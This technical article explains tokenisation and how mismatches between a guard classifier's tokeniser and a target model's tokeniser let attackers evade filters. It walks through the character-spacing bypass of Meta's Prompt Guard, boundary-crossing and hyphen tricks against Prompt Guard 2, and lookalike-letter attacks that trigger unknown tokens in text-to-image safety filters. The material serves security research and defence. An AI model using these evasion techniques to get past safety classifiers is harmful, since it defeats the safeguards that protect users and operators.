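# Tokenisation and adversarial prompts: when different strings become the same model input

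## How text becomes model input, and where different strings can coincide

Before a large language model processes text, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a word ending or a single byte. It then replaces each token with its identifier, a whole number. The model looks up a vector for each identifier and does everything else with those vectors, so it cannot distinguish two different strings that the tokeniser converts to the same list of identifiers.

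This matters for security because people attack language models with carefully chosen text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page it is summarising. To defend against these attacks, operators often add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller classifier that checks the main model's input or output. The main model, which the attacker wants to influence, is the target model. The guard and target frequently have different tokenisers, so the same string can become quite different inputs to each. Attackers can exploit this difference if they find text that the guard classifies as harmless but that still works on the target.

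### One sentence, step by step

This example uses the sentence "Púg hugs bun" and a toy tokeniser with ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9 in this order: b, g, h, n, p, s, u, ug, un and hug. The vocabulary comes from a worked example in *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson by Hugging Face, a company whose open-source software many developers use to run tokenisers.

The computer stores the sentence as Unicode code points, one number per character. The sentence has twelve code points, including U+0050 for P, U+0068 for h and U+00FA for ú. But ú can also be stored as a plain u (U+0075) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). Stored this way, the sentence looks the same on screen but has thirteen code points.

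The next step is normalisation, a general clean-up of the text. The toy tokeniser lower-cases everything and strips accents, which gives "pug hugs bun". One version of Google's BERT, an older model that many classifiers build on, does the same. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, its tokeniser turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". The step is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, the reference page for people who build tokenisers.

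The tokeniser then splits the text into rough pieces, usually at spaces and punctuation, and no token can span two pieces. Here the pieces are pug, hugs and bun. The rules for this pre-splitting vary a good deal. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tokenisers cannot hold "New York" as one token, however often it occurs, because they split at the space, and that GPT-4's rules split "1337" into "133" and "7".

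Segmentation splits these chunks into the tokens p and ug, hug and s, and b and un, whose identifiers are 4, 7, 9, 5, 0 and 8. Each identifier selects a row of the embedding table, a grid of learned numbers with one row per token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) describes the identifier as a lookup key. The model receives these six rows as vectors. Different identifiers give different vectors unless two rows hold exactly the same numbers. Whether different sequences can later produce the same hidden states, which the model computes from these vectors, is a separate mathematical question.

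The toy tokeniser discards spaces after using them, so "pughugsbun" produces the same six identifiers as the sentence. Real tokenisers avoid this by marking word boundaries. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, keeps each space as part of a token, and BERT adds a prefix to every piece that continues a word. These methods don't always preserve the exact spacing. In a Hugging Face example with a double space, "Hello, how are  you?", GPT-2's tokeniser keeps both spaces, while those of BERT and Google's T5 lose one.

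### How the algorithms segment a word

Most segmentation in practice uses the byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or Unigram algorithm. Hugging Face runs all three on the same tiny corpus, in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

Byte-pair encoding starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is big enough. In a toy corpus where u and g appear together 20 times, the first new token is ug, followed by un with 16 occurrences and hug with 15. To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, so "bug" becomes b and ug.

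The order in which a tokeniser applies its merges can rule out splits that the vocabulary would allow. Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *LangMAP*, give the example of the German *Rathaus*, "city hall". A tokeniser fitted mostly to English merges t with h very early, so it joins the t of *Rat* to the h of *haus* before it can form either word. It then cannot produce the natural split, even if both words are in the vocabulary.

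WordPiece, which Google developed for BERT, also learns by merging, but it scores each pair by its frequency divided by the product of the frequencies of its parts. Google never published the training code, so Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* offers a reconstruction. The score favours pairs whose parts seldom occur elsewhere. In its example, u and g are the most common pair but score 20/(36 × 20), or 1/36, because u is so frequent. The pair g and s scores 5/(20 × 5), or 1/20, and merges first. WordPiece also encodes words differently, without merge rules. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts there and repeats the process on the rest. "Hugs" becomes hug and s, whereas replaying the merges would have given hu and gs.

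Unigram training works in the opposite direction, starting with an oversized vocabulary and pruning the tokens whose removal least reduces the probability of the corpus. Each remaining token has a probability, and the tokeniser chooses the segmentation with the highest product of probabilities. With the frequencies in Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, where all counts add up to 210, splitting "pug" into p and ug has probability 17/210 × 20/210, or about 0.0077, while splitting it into three letters has probability of about 0.0013. The split into pu and g is as probable as p and ug, so the tokeniser keeps whichever it encounters first. For longer words, a dynamic-programming method called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best split without listing them all.

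A tokeniser also has to handle characters that were absent from its training text. Older tokenisers replace them with the unknown token, a single identifier for everything the vocabulary cannot represent. Byte-level tokenisers avoid the problem by working on the bytes in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and every character is some sequence of them (ú is two, an emoji typically four), so a vocabulary that contains all 256 can represent any text. GPT-2 runs byte-pair encoding on top of bytes. Other tokenisers work on characters and use bytes only for characters missing from their vocabulary. ByT5, a Google model, uses single bytes as tokens and learns no larger ones, which makes its token sequences longer. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word.

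### Collisions that really happen

A collision, in the strict sense, is a pair of different inputs that a mapping sends to the same output. Most collisions in tokenisers arise during normalisation, before segmentation.

Unicode provides four standard clean-ups. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) bases them on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings, such as the two spellings of ú, represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. The Consortium tells programs to treat them as equal. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that may look or behave differently, such as a full-width letter and an ordinary one, or a superscript digit and a plain one.

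NFD and NFC handle only canonical equivalents. NFD breaks composite characters into base letters and accents and puts the accents into a fixed order; NFC does that and then recombines them where it can. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also handle compatibility equivalents. NFKC turns the full-width Ａ into A, the ligature ﬁ into the letters f and i, and ² into 2. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", since the distinctions they erase sometimes carry meaning, as when 4² (sixteen) becomes 42.

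| Step | Two different inputs | Common result |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | ú as one code point; u plus a combining accent | ú |
| NFKC | full-width Ａ; ordinary A | A |
| NFKC | 4²; 42 | 42 |
| Lower-casing | Polish; polish | polish |
| Accent stripping | résumé; resume | resume |
| Whitespace clean-up | two spaces; one space | one space |
| Unknown token (toy WordPiece) | mug; bum | the unknown token |

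All four Unicode normalisation forms leave plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation) unchanged. They also leave many lookalikes distinct. A Cyrillic а and a Latin a can be indistinguishable on screen, but they are different letters in Unicode, and no normalisation form merges them. When a prompt is assembled from parts, joining two normalised strings does not always give a normalised string. If one part ends in the letter a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the joined text is not in NFC, even though each part is on its own.

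The last row of the table shows a collision during segmentation. WordPiece replaces a whole word with a single unknown token when it cannot match a piece of it. The toy vocabulary has no "m", so "mug" and "bum" both become that token. Byte-pair encoding replaces only the missing character, so "mug" becomes the unknown token followed by "ug". But "tug" becomes the same two tokens, because the toy vocabulary has no "t" either.

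Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen tokenisers in use and found that ten apply no Unicode normalisation, including those of GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2. Qwen-3 and Aya use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD, and only XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, uses NFKC. Twelve of the fourteen can represent any character through bytes. The exceptions are TokenMonster, which ignores characters outside its vocabulary, and multilingual BERT, which has an unknown token. Multilingual BERT and XGLM also reduce every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space. BERT-family tokenisers tend to clean up text heavily, with options in Hugging Face's *Normalizers* for removing control characters, lower-casing and stripping accents.

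The chat models in that sample therefore merge few strings or none, and the models that merge many are older or more specialised. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports a similar pattern. All four tokenisers that failed to reproduce their input in its audit belonged to translation models or encoders, which are BERT-style models that read text but do not generate it. (The audit excluded Mistral-Large-3, which also failed when loaded through a standard software library.) Encoders are the usual basis for small classifiers, so the lossy tokenisers are concentrated in the kind of model developers use to build guards.

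### Encoder, decoder and injectivity

Let Σ* be the set of all character strings and Δ* the set of all token sequences. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) defines a tokeniser as a pair of maps consisting of an encoder τ from Σ* to Δ* and a decoder κ from Δ* back to Σ*. The definition allows both maps to be random, but byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram in its normal use always give the same output for the same input.

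A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. A tokeniser is exact if encoding a string with τ and then decoding it with κ always returns the original string, so κ(τ(s)) = s for all s. An exact tokeniser must have an injective encoder. In the ordinary case, this is because if τ(s) = τ(t), applying κ to both sides gives s = t. If an encoder maps two different strings to the same token sequence, the decoder can return only one of them, so the tokeniser is not exact.

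Gastaldi and colleagues are mainly concerned with how this affects a model's probabilities. They call a tokeniser consistent with respect to a probability distribution p over strings if passing p through the encoder and then the decoder gives p back, κτp = p. Their central theorem is that a model which learns the correct distribution of token sequences will also produce the correct distribution of text if and only if the tokeniser is consistent. Suppose there are only two strings, "resume", which people write 70 per cent of the time, and "résumé", which they write 30 per cent of the time. A tokeniser that strips accents turns both into the same tokens, which decode to "resume", so even a model that learns the token distribution correctly will write "resume" every time.

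Consistency is weaker than exactness because it depends on p. A tokeniser can be perfectly consistent with ordinary text and still merge different strings, provided those strings never occur in ordinary text. That may be good enough for training a language model, but attackers will deliberately choose such strings. A security engineer therefore wants exactness, or at least an injective encoder, over every string that an outsider can submit.

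Encoders often look injective in abstract descriptions, but Gastaldi and colleagues observe that implementations can lose this property through lower-casing, accent stripping, punctuation removal, uniform whitespace and the unknown token. Engineers can check for such losses with a round-trip test, which encodes a text, decodes the result and compares it with the original. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokeniser measurements, attributes failures of this test to Unicode normalisation, unknown tokens and whitespace handling. It reports the share of texts that come back exactly and an error rate per character. A low error rate is reassuring about average quality, but much less so about whether different strings become the same input, since 4² and 42 differ by a single character.

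Hugging Face explains that the decoder in SentencePiece, a widely used tokeniser program, recovers the normalised text. Despite its reputation for being reversible, SentencePiece therefore can't restore an input that normalisation has changed. If the decoded text differs from the original, the two strings don't necessarily collide, because the decoder may have introduced the difference, for instance by adding a space. The collision is certain only if the decoded text encodes to the same tokens as the original.

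The decoder has its own version of the problem. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens, a, b and ab, and a decoder that joins tokens together. Four token sequences decode to the string "abab":

- a, b, a, b
- ab, a, b
- a, b, ab
- ab, ab

The decoder is many-to-one. Each further "ab" in the string doubles the number of token sequences that decode to it, so ten repetitions have 1,024 tokenisations. The encoder produces only one of them. With the single merge rule "join a and b", it always encodes "abab" as ab, ab, which is the canonical tokenisation. The other three are non-canonical. Non-canonical tokenisations are also normal in real vocabularies. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes encoding as typically injective and decoding as not, and gives the example of "hello", which can be decoded from he and llo or from hell and o.

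Models can also produce non-canonical sequences without any attacker. A model generates text one token at a time, and Gastaldi and colleagues note that the usual final step of a neural network gives every sequence a probability above zero. The model therefore sometimes spells a word with tokens that its own encoder would not have chosen. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Meta's Llama 2 7B. Decoding and re-encoding typically affected fewer than 0.3 per cent of tokens, but 33.6 per cent of 200-token texts contained at least one affected token. The two figures are consistent, because if mismatches were independent, a rate of about 0.2 per cent per token would affect a third of texts of that length.

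### Compression does not force collisions

Byte-pair encoding began as a compression algorithm, and tokenisers do shorten text, but a shorter list of tokens does not have to lose information. Shortening therefore does not by itself make different strings collide. Nor does a finite vocabulary, even though the number of possible texts is infinite.

Merging tokens loses no information, because each merge replaces two neighbouring tokens with one new token that stands for exactly that pair, and the decoder can always turn it back into that pair. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser encodes "This is some text", which is 17 bytes long, in 4 tokens. The list is shorter because each entry comes from a set of about 50,000 tokens instead of 256 bytes, and so carries more information.

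Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser, each on about 100 billion tokens. This was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5, or one byte per token, and 471 gigabytes for Gemma-2, or 4.7 bytes per token. Although Gemma-2's tokeniser compresses text far more, it applies no Unicode normalisation, falls back on bytes for unfamiliar characters and preserves whitespace. The clear cases of loss in the sample are XGLM and multilingual BERT, which lose information through clean-up and, in BERT's case, the unknown token. A designer could drop these features and keep the compression.

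A finite vocabulary would force collisions only if every text had to fit into a fixed number of tokens. Token sequences vary in length, so there are enough for every text to have its own. The toy tokeniser's seven letters form 117,649 strings of length six, while its ten tokens form a million sequences of that length. Similarly, a computer can store every file using only 0s and 1s and still tell different files apart.

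With only a and b in the vocabulary, each string has exactly one token sequence. Adding the token ab allows shorter encodings but also makes some sequences redundant, because the string ab can now be encoded as either ab or a followed by b. This kind of compression can therefore give one string many tokenisations, but it doesn't give different strings the same token sequence.

The finite-vocabulary argument does apply under some limits. If a system cuts off its input after a fixed number of tokens, any two texts that differ only beyond the cut become the same input. The unknown token is a similar limit, because it represents an unbounded set of words with one identifier.

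### Three relations between strings, tokens and meanings

People discussing adversarial prompts tend to use "the same input" for at least three relations between strings, which arise at different points and call for different defences.

When an encoder maps different strings to the same tokens, the effect of this collision depends on whether it happens in the guard model or the target model. If the guard's tokeniser merges strings that the target's keeps apart, the guard gives the same verdict for all of them, and may base it on a cleaned-up text that the target never receives. If the target's tokeniser does the merging, an attacker can write a request in full-width letters, which the guard processes as unfamiliar symbols and the target's NFKC step turns back into plain words. Extra training can't help a model separate strings that arrive as identical tokens, so the collision has to be fixed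 in the tokeniser or in the text before it gets there.

**One string can have many token sequences.** The bytes are identical, but they are split into tokens differently. If a service accepts only strings, its encoder produces the canonical tokenisation, so users cannot choose another sequence for the input. Anyone who can pass token identifiers directly to the target model, for example by running it on their own computer, can choose another sequence. A guard that receives the decoded text will then tokenise it again and check a sequence that the target did not process. The same mismatch can occur without an attack when a guard checks the target's output. A program can detect the mismatch by decoding the tokens and re-encoding the text. *Look It Up* does this after each new token and compares only the lengths of the two sequences, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token on Llama 2 7B.

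**Different tokens, same meaning.** Misspellings, synonyms and translations produce different tokens from the original word, even when the encoder is perfectly injective. The model treats them as similar only to the extent that it has learned to. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this by altering simple questions without changing their meaning, for instance by using Cyrillic lookalikes, omitting accents or circling letters. All fourteen of their models struggled with Unicode styling, though ByT5 and TokenMonster were more robust overall than the standard tokenisers. A disguised word can therefore get past a guard that does not recognise it and still be understood by the target, which may be larger and trained on far more text. A round-trip test will not detect this, because both tokenisers preserve every character.

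## Llama Prompt Guard: a safety filter that deletes spaces

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 alongside its Llama 3.1 language models. This small model labels a text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak before the text reaches the target model. Meta made it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft, which meant training it further on examples of attacks and harmless text. The "86M" in the full name, Prompt-Guard-86M, refers to the 86 million parameters in the main network. The whole model has about 279 million, and nearly all the others are in the embedding table, which has a row for every token in a large multilingual vocabulary.

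Meta did not claim that the filter would stop every attack. It argued in the model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, that an attacker would have to find a prompt that defeated both Prompt Guard and the language model behind it. It also reported that elaborate jailbreaks tend to be easier for the small classifier to detect.

### The spacing attack of 2024

Within a week of Prompt Guard's release, the security company Robust Intelligence published a simple way around it. *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) describes removing a prompt's punctuation and putting a space between all its characters, so that "teapot!" becomes "t e a p o t". The company tried this on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 in their original form but only one after the change.

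The 100 per cent score overstates how well the first version worked, because the test contained no harmless prompts and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored the same. Meta later reported that, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts, the first version caught only 21.2 per cent of attacks in a private benchmark. But the lack of harmless prompts does not easily explain the fall in detection, since changing only the formatting switched 449 of the 450 requests from "attack" to "benign".

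Robust Intelligence found the weakness by comparing Prompt Guard's embeddings with those of the original mDeBERTa. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors on the training examples. A token's embedding affects the output only when that token is in the text, so tokens that seldom occur in the training examples change little. The company measured the change for each token by its mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the old and new vectors. If a token's vector has d numbers, e₁ to e_d before fine-tuning and f₁ to f_d afterwards, the measure is

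(|f₁ − e₁| + … + |f_d − e_d|) / d.

For example, a vector that goes from (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, −0.5, −0.1) has a mean absolute error of (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or 0.1. The real changes averaged less than 0.0003 across the tokens that the two models share. Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" had comparatively large changes. Robust Intelligence linked "poem" to a known attack that asks a chatbot to repeat the word forever. Emojis, special characters and single English letters barely changed. The small changes to letters suggested that the classifier had learned little about text made up of separate letters.

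The comparison helped show where to attack, but it doesn't establish why the attack worked. Fine-tuning also changes the layers above the embedding table, and these can learn to use a token whose vector stays the same. Perhaps the training examples contained very little text spelled out letter by letter. That gap would explain the unchanged embeddings, and the classifier would fail because the whole pattern was unfamiliar.

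The guard received "teapot" and "t e a p o t" as different inputs, so there was no collision at this stage. The attack relied on the target still understanding the spaced-out text, and Robust Intelligence reported that language models do. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, ChatGPT and Claude both understood a spaced-out request for their hidden instructions but refused it. Their refusals fit Meta's argument for two barriers, since a target can still refuse a request that a filter would let through, though a target with weaker safety training might well comply.

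Robust Intelligence wrote at the time that Meta was working on a fix. Cisco, which later bought the company, changed its copy of the post to say that Meta had fixed the problem, but did not explain how. In March 2025, the security company Mindgard disclosed other attacks that could fully evade the original classifier or greatly reduce its accuracy (*Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion*, 2025).

### Meta's repair

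Prompt Guard 2 followed in April 2025. It comes as a multilingual model with 86 million parameters in its main network and a faster model with 22 million. Both use only two labels, benign and malicious. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as the jailbreak detector in a wider set of guardrails for AI agents, which Meta uses in production.

The model card, which Meta published with its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), lists "adversarial-attack resistant tokenization" among the changes. Its stated purpose is to counter "whitespace manipulations and fragmented tokens", which closely matches the 2024 attack. Meta's documentation, *PromptGuard 2*, calls the change a "tokenization fix". Both descriptions give the purpose of the change but don't explain how it works.

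Version 2 performed much better than version 1 in Meta's own tests. The larger model caught 97.5 per cent of attacks in the private benchmark, compared with 21.2 per cent for version 1, again with false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, it prevented 81.2 per cent of attacks, up from 67.6 per cent, at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3 per cent.

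These figures don't show whether the new tokenisation helped, because Meta also expanded the training data, added examples from its own attacks on earlier versions, and changed the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Meta credits the new loss function with the large gain on the private benchmark. To test the tokenisation, researchers would have to run the same classifier with and without it, on both ordinary and spaced-out prompts.

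### What the new normaliser does

Adam Chester, a security engineer at the company SpecterOps, found the mechanism in the tokeniser's configuration file, which anyone can download with the model. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, lists five normalisation steps for the 86M model:

1. Replace every run of two or more spaces with one space.
2. Delete every space.
3. Apply NFKC.
4. Delete every space again.
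5. Apply NFKC again.

The first step is redundant because the second would delete the extra spaces anyway. The second deletion is useful, though, because NFKC turns non-breaking spaces and several other special spaces into ordinary ones. Chester ran the normaliser on "hi there this is a test" and got "hitherethisisatest".

Once the normaliser deletes the spaces, "t e a p o t" and "teapot" are the same string, so they have the same tokens and must get the same score. The classifier needs no training examples to treat them as equivalent. The 2024 attack also removed punctuation, which the normaliser doesn't restore.

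The same operation merges phrases that differ in meaning. "An ice cream" and "a nice cream" both become "anicecream". That string has nine gaps between its ten letters, and each gap may or may not contain a space, so the guard receives the same input for 2⁹, or 512, different spacings, not counting those with repeated spaces. Phrases that differ by a single space can even have opposite meanings, as with "the key is now here" and "the key is nowhere".

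### How tokens cross the old word boundaries

After normalisation, the guard's tokeniser divides the joined-up letters into tokens using Unigram segmentation, which chooses the split with the highest product of token probabilities. The configuration file stores each probability as a logarithm, so the tokeniser can add instead of multiplying. For example, the entry for "their" is about −9.806, or a probability of roughly 1 in 18,000.

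Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an" has probability 1/100, "ice" 1/4,000, "a" 1/50 and "nice" 1/1,000. There are two natural ways to divide the start of "anicecream":

- an + ice: 1/100 × 1/4,000 = 1/400,000
- a + nice: 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,000

Both splits continue with "cream", so its probability doesn't affect the comparison. The second split is eight times as probable, so the tokeniser chooses it even if the user typed "an ice cream". A target model whose tokeniser keeps the spaces still receives "an", "ice" and "cream" in some form.

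The effect also appears in real prompts. In Chester's output for an ordinary English sentence, "and refuse" becomes the tokens "andre" and "fuse", while "in any" becomes "ina" and "ny". The vocabulary is multilingual, and "andre" is a common word in Danish and Norwegian as well as a name, which may be why its probability is high enough for the tokeniser to choose it.

Most tokenisers prevent such crossings by splitting at spaces or marking the start of each word. Prompt Guard 2's vocabulary still contains tokens with this mark, such as "▁60" and "▁sobre", but with spaces deleted they can match only at the start of a text. The classifier therefore represents most words with tokens meant for the middle or end of a word. In Chester's output, "completely" becomes "complete" and "ly", and "instructions" becomes "instruction" and "s".

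Chester presents this as a problem with Unigram segmentation, in contrast to the byte-pair encoding used by DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The deletion of spaces seems more important, because byte-pair encoding would also cross word boundaries if it received the same joined-up text. With the toy tokeniser from the previous section, "gnu nub" normally becomes g, n, u and n, u, b. Without the space, the merge rule for "un" joins the last letter of the first word to the first letter of the second, giving g, n, un, u, b. *TokenBreak* (2025) also found that classifiers using Unigram segmentation resisted an attack that adds letters to words, so the method is not weak against every disguise.

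### Chester's tests

An attacker can cause such crossings by adding a word whose ending combines with the start of the next one. A harmless example is adding "car" before "pet shop". After the guard deletes the spaces, its tokeniser may produce "carpet" and "shop", so a classifier that relies on the token "pet" no longer receives it. The target model still receives "car pet shop", which is odd but readable.

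To find useful additions, Chester first used a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to the classifier's score. Most of the evidence for "malicious" came from a few words typical of prompt injections. He then wrote a program that tried every vocabulary entry in front of a chosen word and kept those that made the word's usual token disappear. Many were fragments, so he extended them by hand into real words that roughly fitted the sentence. He scored the new prompt, looked for tokens that still contributed to the "malicious" score, and repeated these steps.

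Before working out this method, he also tried putting hyphens inside words. The normaliser doesn't delete hyphens, so they still break words into fragments, even though Meta had said its fix targeted fragmented tokens. The table lists the classifier's label and confidence for each type of prompt.

| Prompt in Chester's tests | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection, two sentences | malicious | 99.7% |
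| First sentence only, with hyphens inside words | benign | 98.9% |
| Another hyphenated prompt, with more text | benign | 99.7% |
| Injection reworded so that tokens cross word boundaries | benign | 82% |
| Short injection in plain words | malicious | 99% |
| The same injection with added words that cause crossings | benign | 99% |

The first comparison is loosely controlled because Chester removed the second sentence when he added the hyphens. The boundary-crossing tests are somewhat better. The classifier still flagged an ordinary rewording that he tried before the one that scored 82 per cent, so changing the vocabulary was not enough by itself. But in the last pair he added several words to a very short prompt, which might have lowered the malicious score even without any crossings. A control prompt that added equally odd words but kept the original tokens intact would have separated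 the two effects.

A successful attack also has to work on the target model. Chester gave the reworded prompt to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose written reasoning showed that it read the text as an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and answer in a playful spelling style. This is direct evidence that one string could look benign to the guard and still convey the intended instruction to a target, but it comes from a single prompt and a single model. *TokenBreak* argues that Chester's method often produces text that the target can't fully understand, which would limit its practical use.

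Chester acknowledges that he can't offer a formula for prompts that always pass the guard and always make sense to the target. His evidence is a set of worked examples that he found by searching for successes. He doesn't report how many attempts failed or give a success rate over a dataset that could be compared with Robust Intelligence's 449 out of 450. The examples prove that the gap exists, but they don't show how often an attacker could use it.

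### Why one repair opened another gap

Because the guard deletes spaces, it gives the same score to any two strings that have the same letters and punctuation in the same order. This works well for "teapot" and "t e a p o t", which have the same meaning for the target, but fails for "now here" and "nowhere", which have different meanings. If one string in such a pair is harmless and the other is an attack, the guard will misclassify one of them, however well Meta trains it.

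Such pairs are probably rare in long prompts. Few long sequences of letters make sense in two ways, which is why English readers can usually work out where the words begin in text without spaces. Chester's altered prompts don't appear to share their letters with any sensible harmless sentence. They still contained the information needed to recognise them, but the classifier failed because its tokeniser grouped their letters misleadingly. More training on text without spaces might therefore help with his examples.

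The repair replaced one kind of unfamiliar input with another. Extra spaces broke familiar words into letters in version 1, while version 2 deletes spaces, which lets parts of neighbouring words form new tokens. An operator could check each text both with and without its spaces and block it if either check flags it. This would address both problems in principle, but it would require a second pass through the classifier and probably cause more false alarms. It also wouldn't help with hyphens. Any scheme for merging strings faces the wider difficulty of deciding which differences an attacker can use and which carry meaning.

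### Later tests

Researchers have continued to test Prompt Guard 2, mostly with other disguises. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025) reports that the Turkish online retailer Trendyol made 100 injection attempts against LlamaFirewall, and the filter blocked about half. The attempts that got through included Turkish phrases and English words with digits in place of letters. Cyber Security News reports that by 3 June 2025 Meta had closed Trendyol's report as "informative", a status bug-bounty programmes generally use for reports they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities.

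*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that version 2 detected between 2 and 23 per cent of the paper's encoded prompts, far fewer than version 1 did, though it doesn't attribute this to the tokeniser. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) compared seven detectors, including the 86M model. It disguised prompts with digits in place of letters, lookalike letters and zero-width characters, so it doesn't measure what happens when a token spans the place where a space was deleted.

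In August 2026, Prompt Guard 2 was still the version Meta recommended in its developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. The original model is still available on Hugging Face, where its listing, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, shows about 4.5 million downloads.

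## Unknown tokens and edited vocabularies: different words, one identifier

Prompt Guard 2 discards the spaces in a prompt but keeps the letters. Some other filters can lose whole words, because their tokenisers replace any word they can't represent with the unknown token. All these words then have the same identifier, so the filter can distinguish them only by the rest of the text. Anyone who can edit a tokeniser's files can also give two ordinary words the same identifier, even if they have opposite meanings.

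### A filter that loses a word the generator keeps

Text-to-image services often run a prompt through a safety filter before passing it to the image generator. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) looked for changes to a prompt that make an unsafe word harder for the filter to recognise than for the generator. One change replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet.

Filters built on BERT use WordPiece, which replaces a whole word with the unknown token if it contains a single unsupported character. Many image generators encode prompts with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match text with images. CLIP uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, so it represents the lookalike character as bytes and can still form ordinary tokens from the surrounding letters.

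Suppose someone replaces the "e" in "teapot" with a lookalike character that the filter's vocabulary lacks. The filter receives the unknown token, as it would if the "e" in "kettle" were replaced the same way. The generator might receive "t", two byte tokens and "apot". This sequence differs from the one it would receive for the altered "kettle", and may be close enough to "teapot" for the generator to draw a teapot.

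Li and colleagues turned this difference into a score for each disguised word:

score = g × r × c

Here g is 1 if the filter's tokeniser produces the unknown token and 0 otherwise, and r is the overlap between the generator's tokens for the original and disguised words. The last factor, c, is the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors for the two words, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. With invented values of 0.5 for r and 0.8 for c, a disguise that triggers the unknown token scores 0.4, and one that doesn't scores 0. An attacker can calculate the score with public software, without sending anything to the service.

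### The test of 31 lookalikes

To check that the unknown token matters, Li and colleagues replaced the letter e in three words with each of 31 lookalike characters. Twenty of these produced the unknown token and 11 did not. The researchers put each altered word into ten prompts and counted how often a classifier's verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

| Evasion rate by group of lookalikes | sex | naked | fucked | All three words |
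|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that produce the unknown token | 90.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| The 11 that do not | 8.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The gap is large, but the unknown-token group's 600 combinations of word, lookalike and prompt amount to only about 30 different inputs. If every altered word becomes the same token, the classifier receives identical input for all 20 versions of a prompt and must give them the same verdict. The rates fit this exactly, since 90, 60 and 40 per cent correspond to nine, six and four prompts out of ten.

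This pattern also helps to identify the classifier's tokeniser. The paper's references list the classifier as DistilRoBERTa, which has a byte-level vocabulary and would give different lookalikes different tokens. But michellejieli, who developed what appears to be the same model, describes it in *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* as a version of DistilBERT, which uses WordPiece.

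The comparison may not isolate the effect of the unknown token. A lookalike can avoid that token because it is in the vocabulary, or because normalisation turns it into a plain e, as accent stripping does with é. In the second case, the filter receives the original word and still flags it. If several of the 11 lookalikes were accented letters, the 6.4 per cent would understate how well other unfamiliar spellings evade the filter.

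Lookalike characters can defeat classifiers that don't need an unknown token. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing 20 per cent of the characters with lookalikes cut its detection rate from 100 to 59 per cent. The paper suggests that the replacements produced rare or unknown tokens, but RoBERTa's vocabulary covers every byte, so rare tokens are the more likely explanation.

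### Why the unknown token is not enough

Li and colleagues call the unknown token "necessary but not sufficient". It doesn't guarantee evasion because BERT's training consists largely of guessing hidden words from their context, so a classifier built on it can sometimes infer what is missing. In the test, the classifier still flagged 36.7 per cent of the prompts in the unknown-token group. "Necessary" describes the paper's screening rule, which rejects any altered word that doesn't trigger the token. The token isn't strictly necessary for evasion, since a few lookalikes that didn't trigger it also worked.

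The generator also has to draw the intended object. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) found that lookalike letters in names such as "Big Ben" could make OpenAI's DALL-E 2 leave the landmark out of the picture. An encoder can keep two words distinct even if the model interprets neither correctly.

The full attack therefore combines lookalikes with euphemisms and added negations. A search program tries combinations for up to 50 rounds. It looks for prompts whose CLIP vectors stay close to the original's and that two public filters, a BERT-style classifier and a language model, both rate as low-risk.

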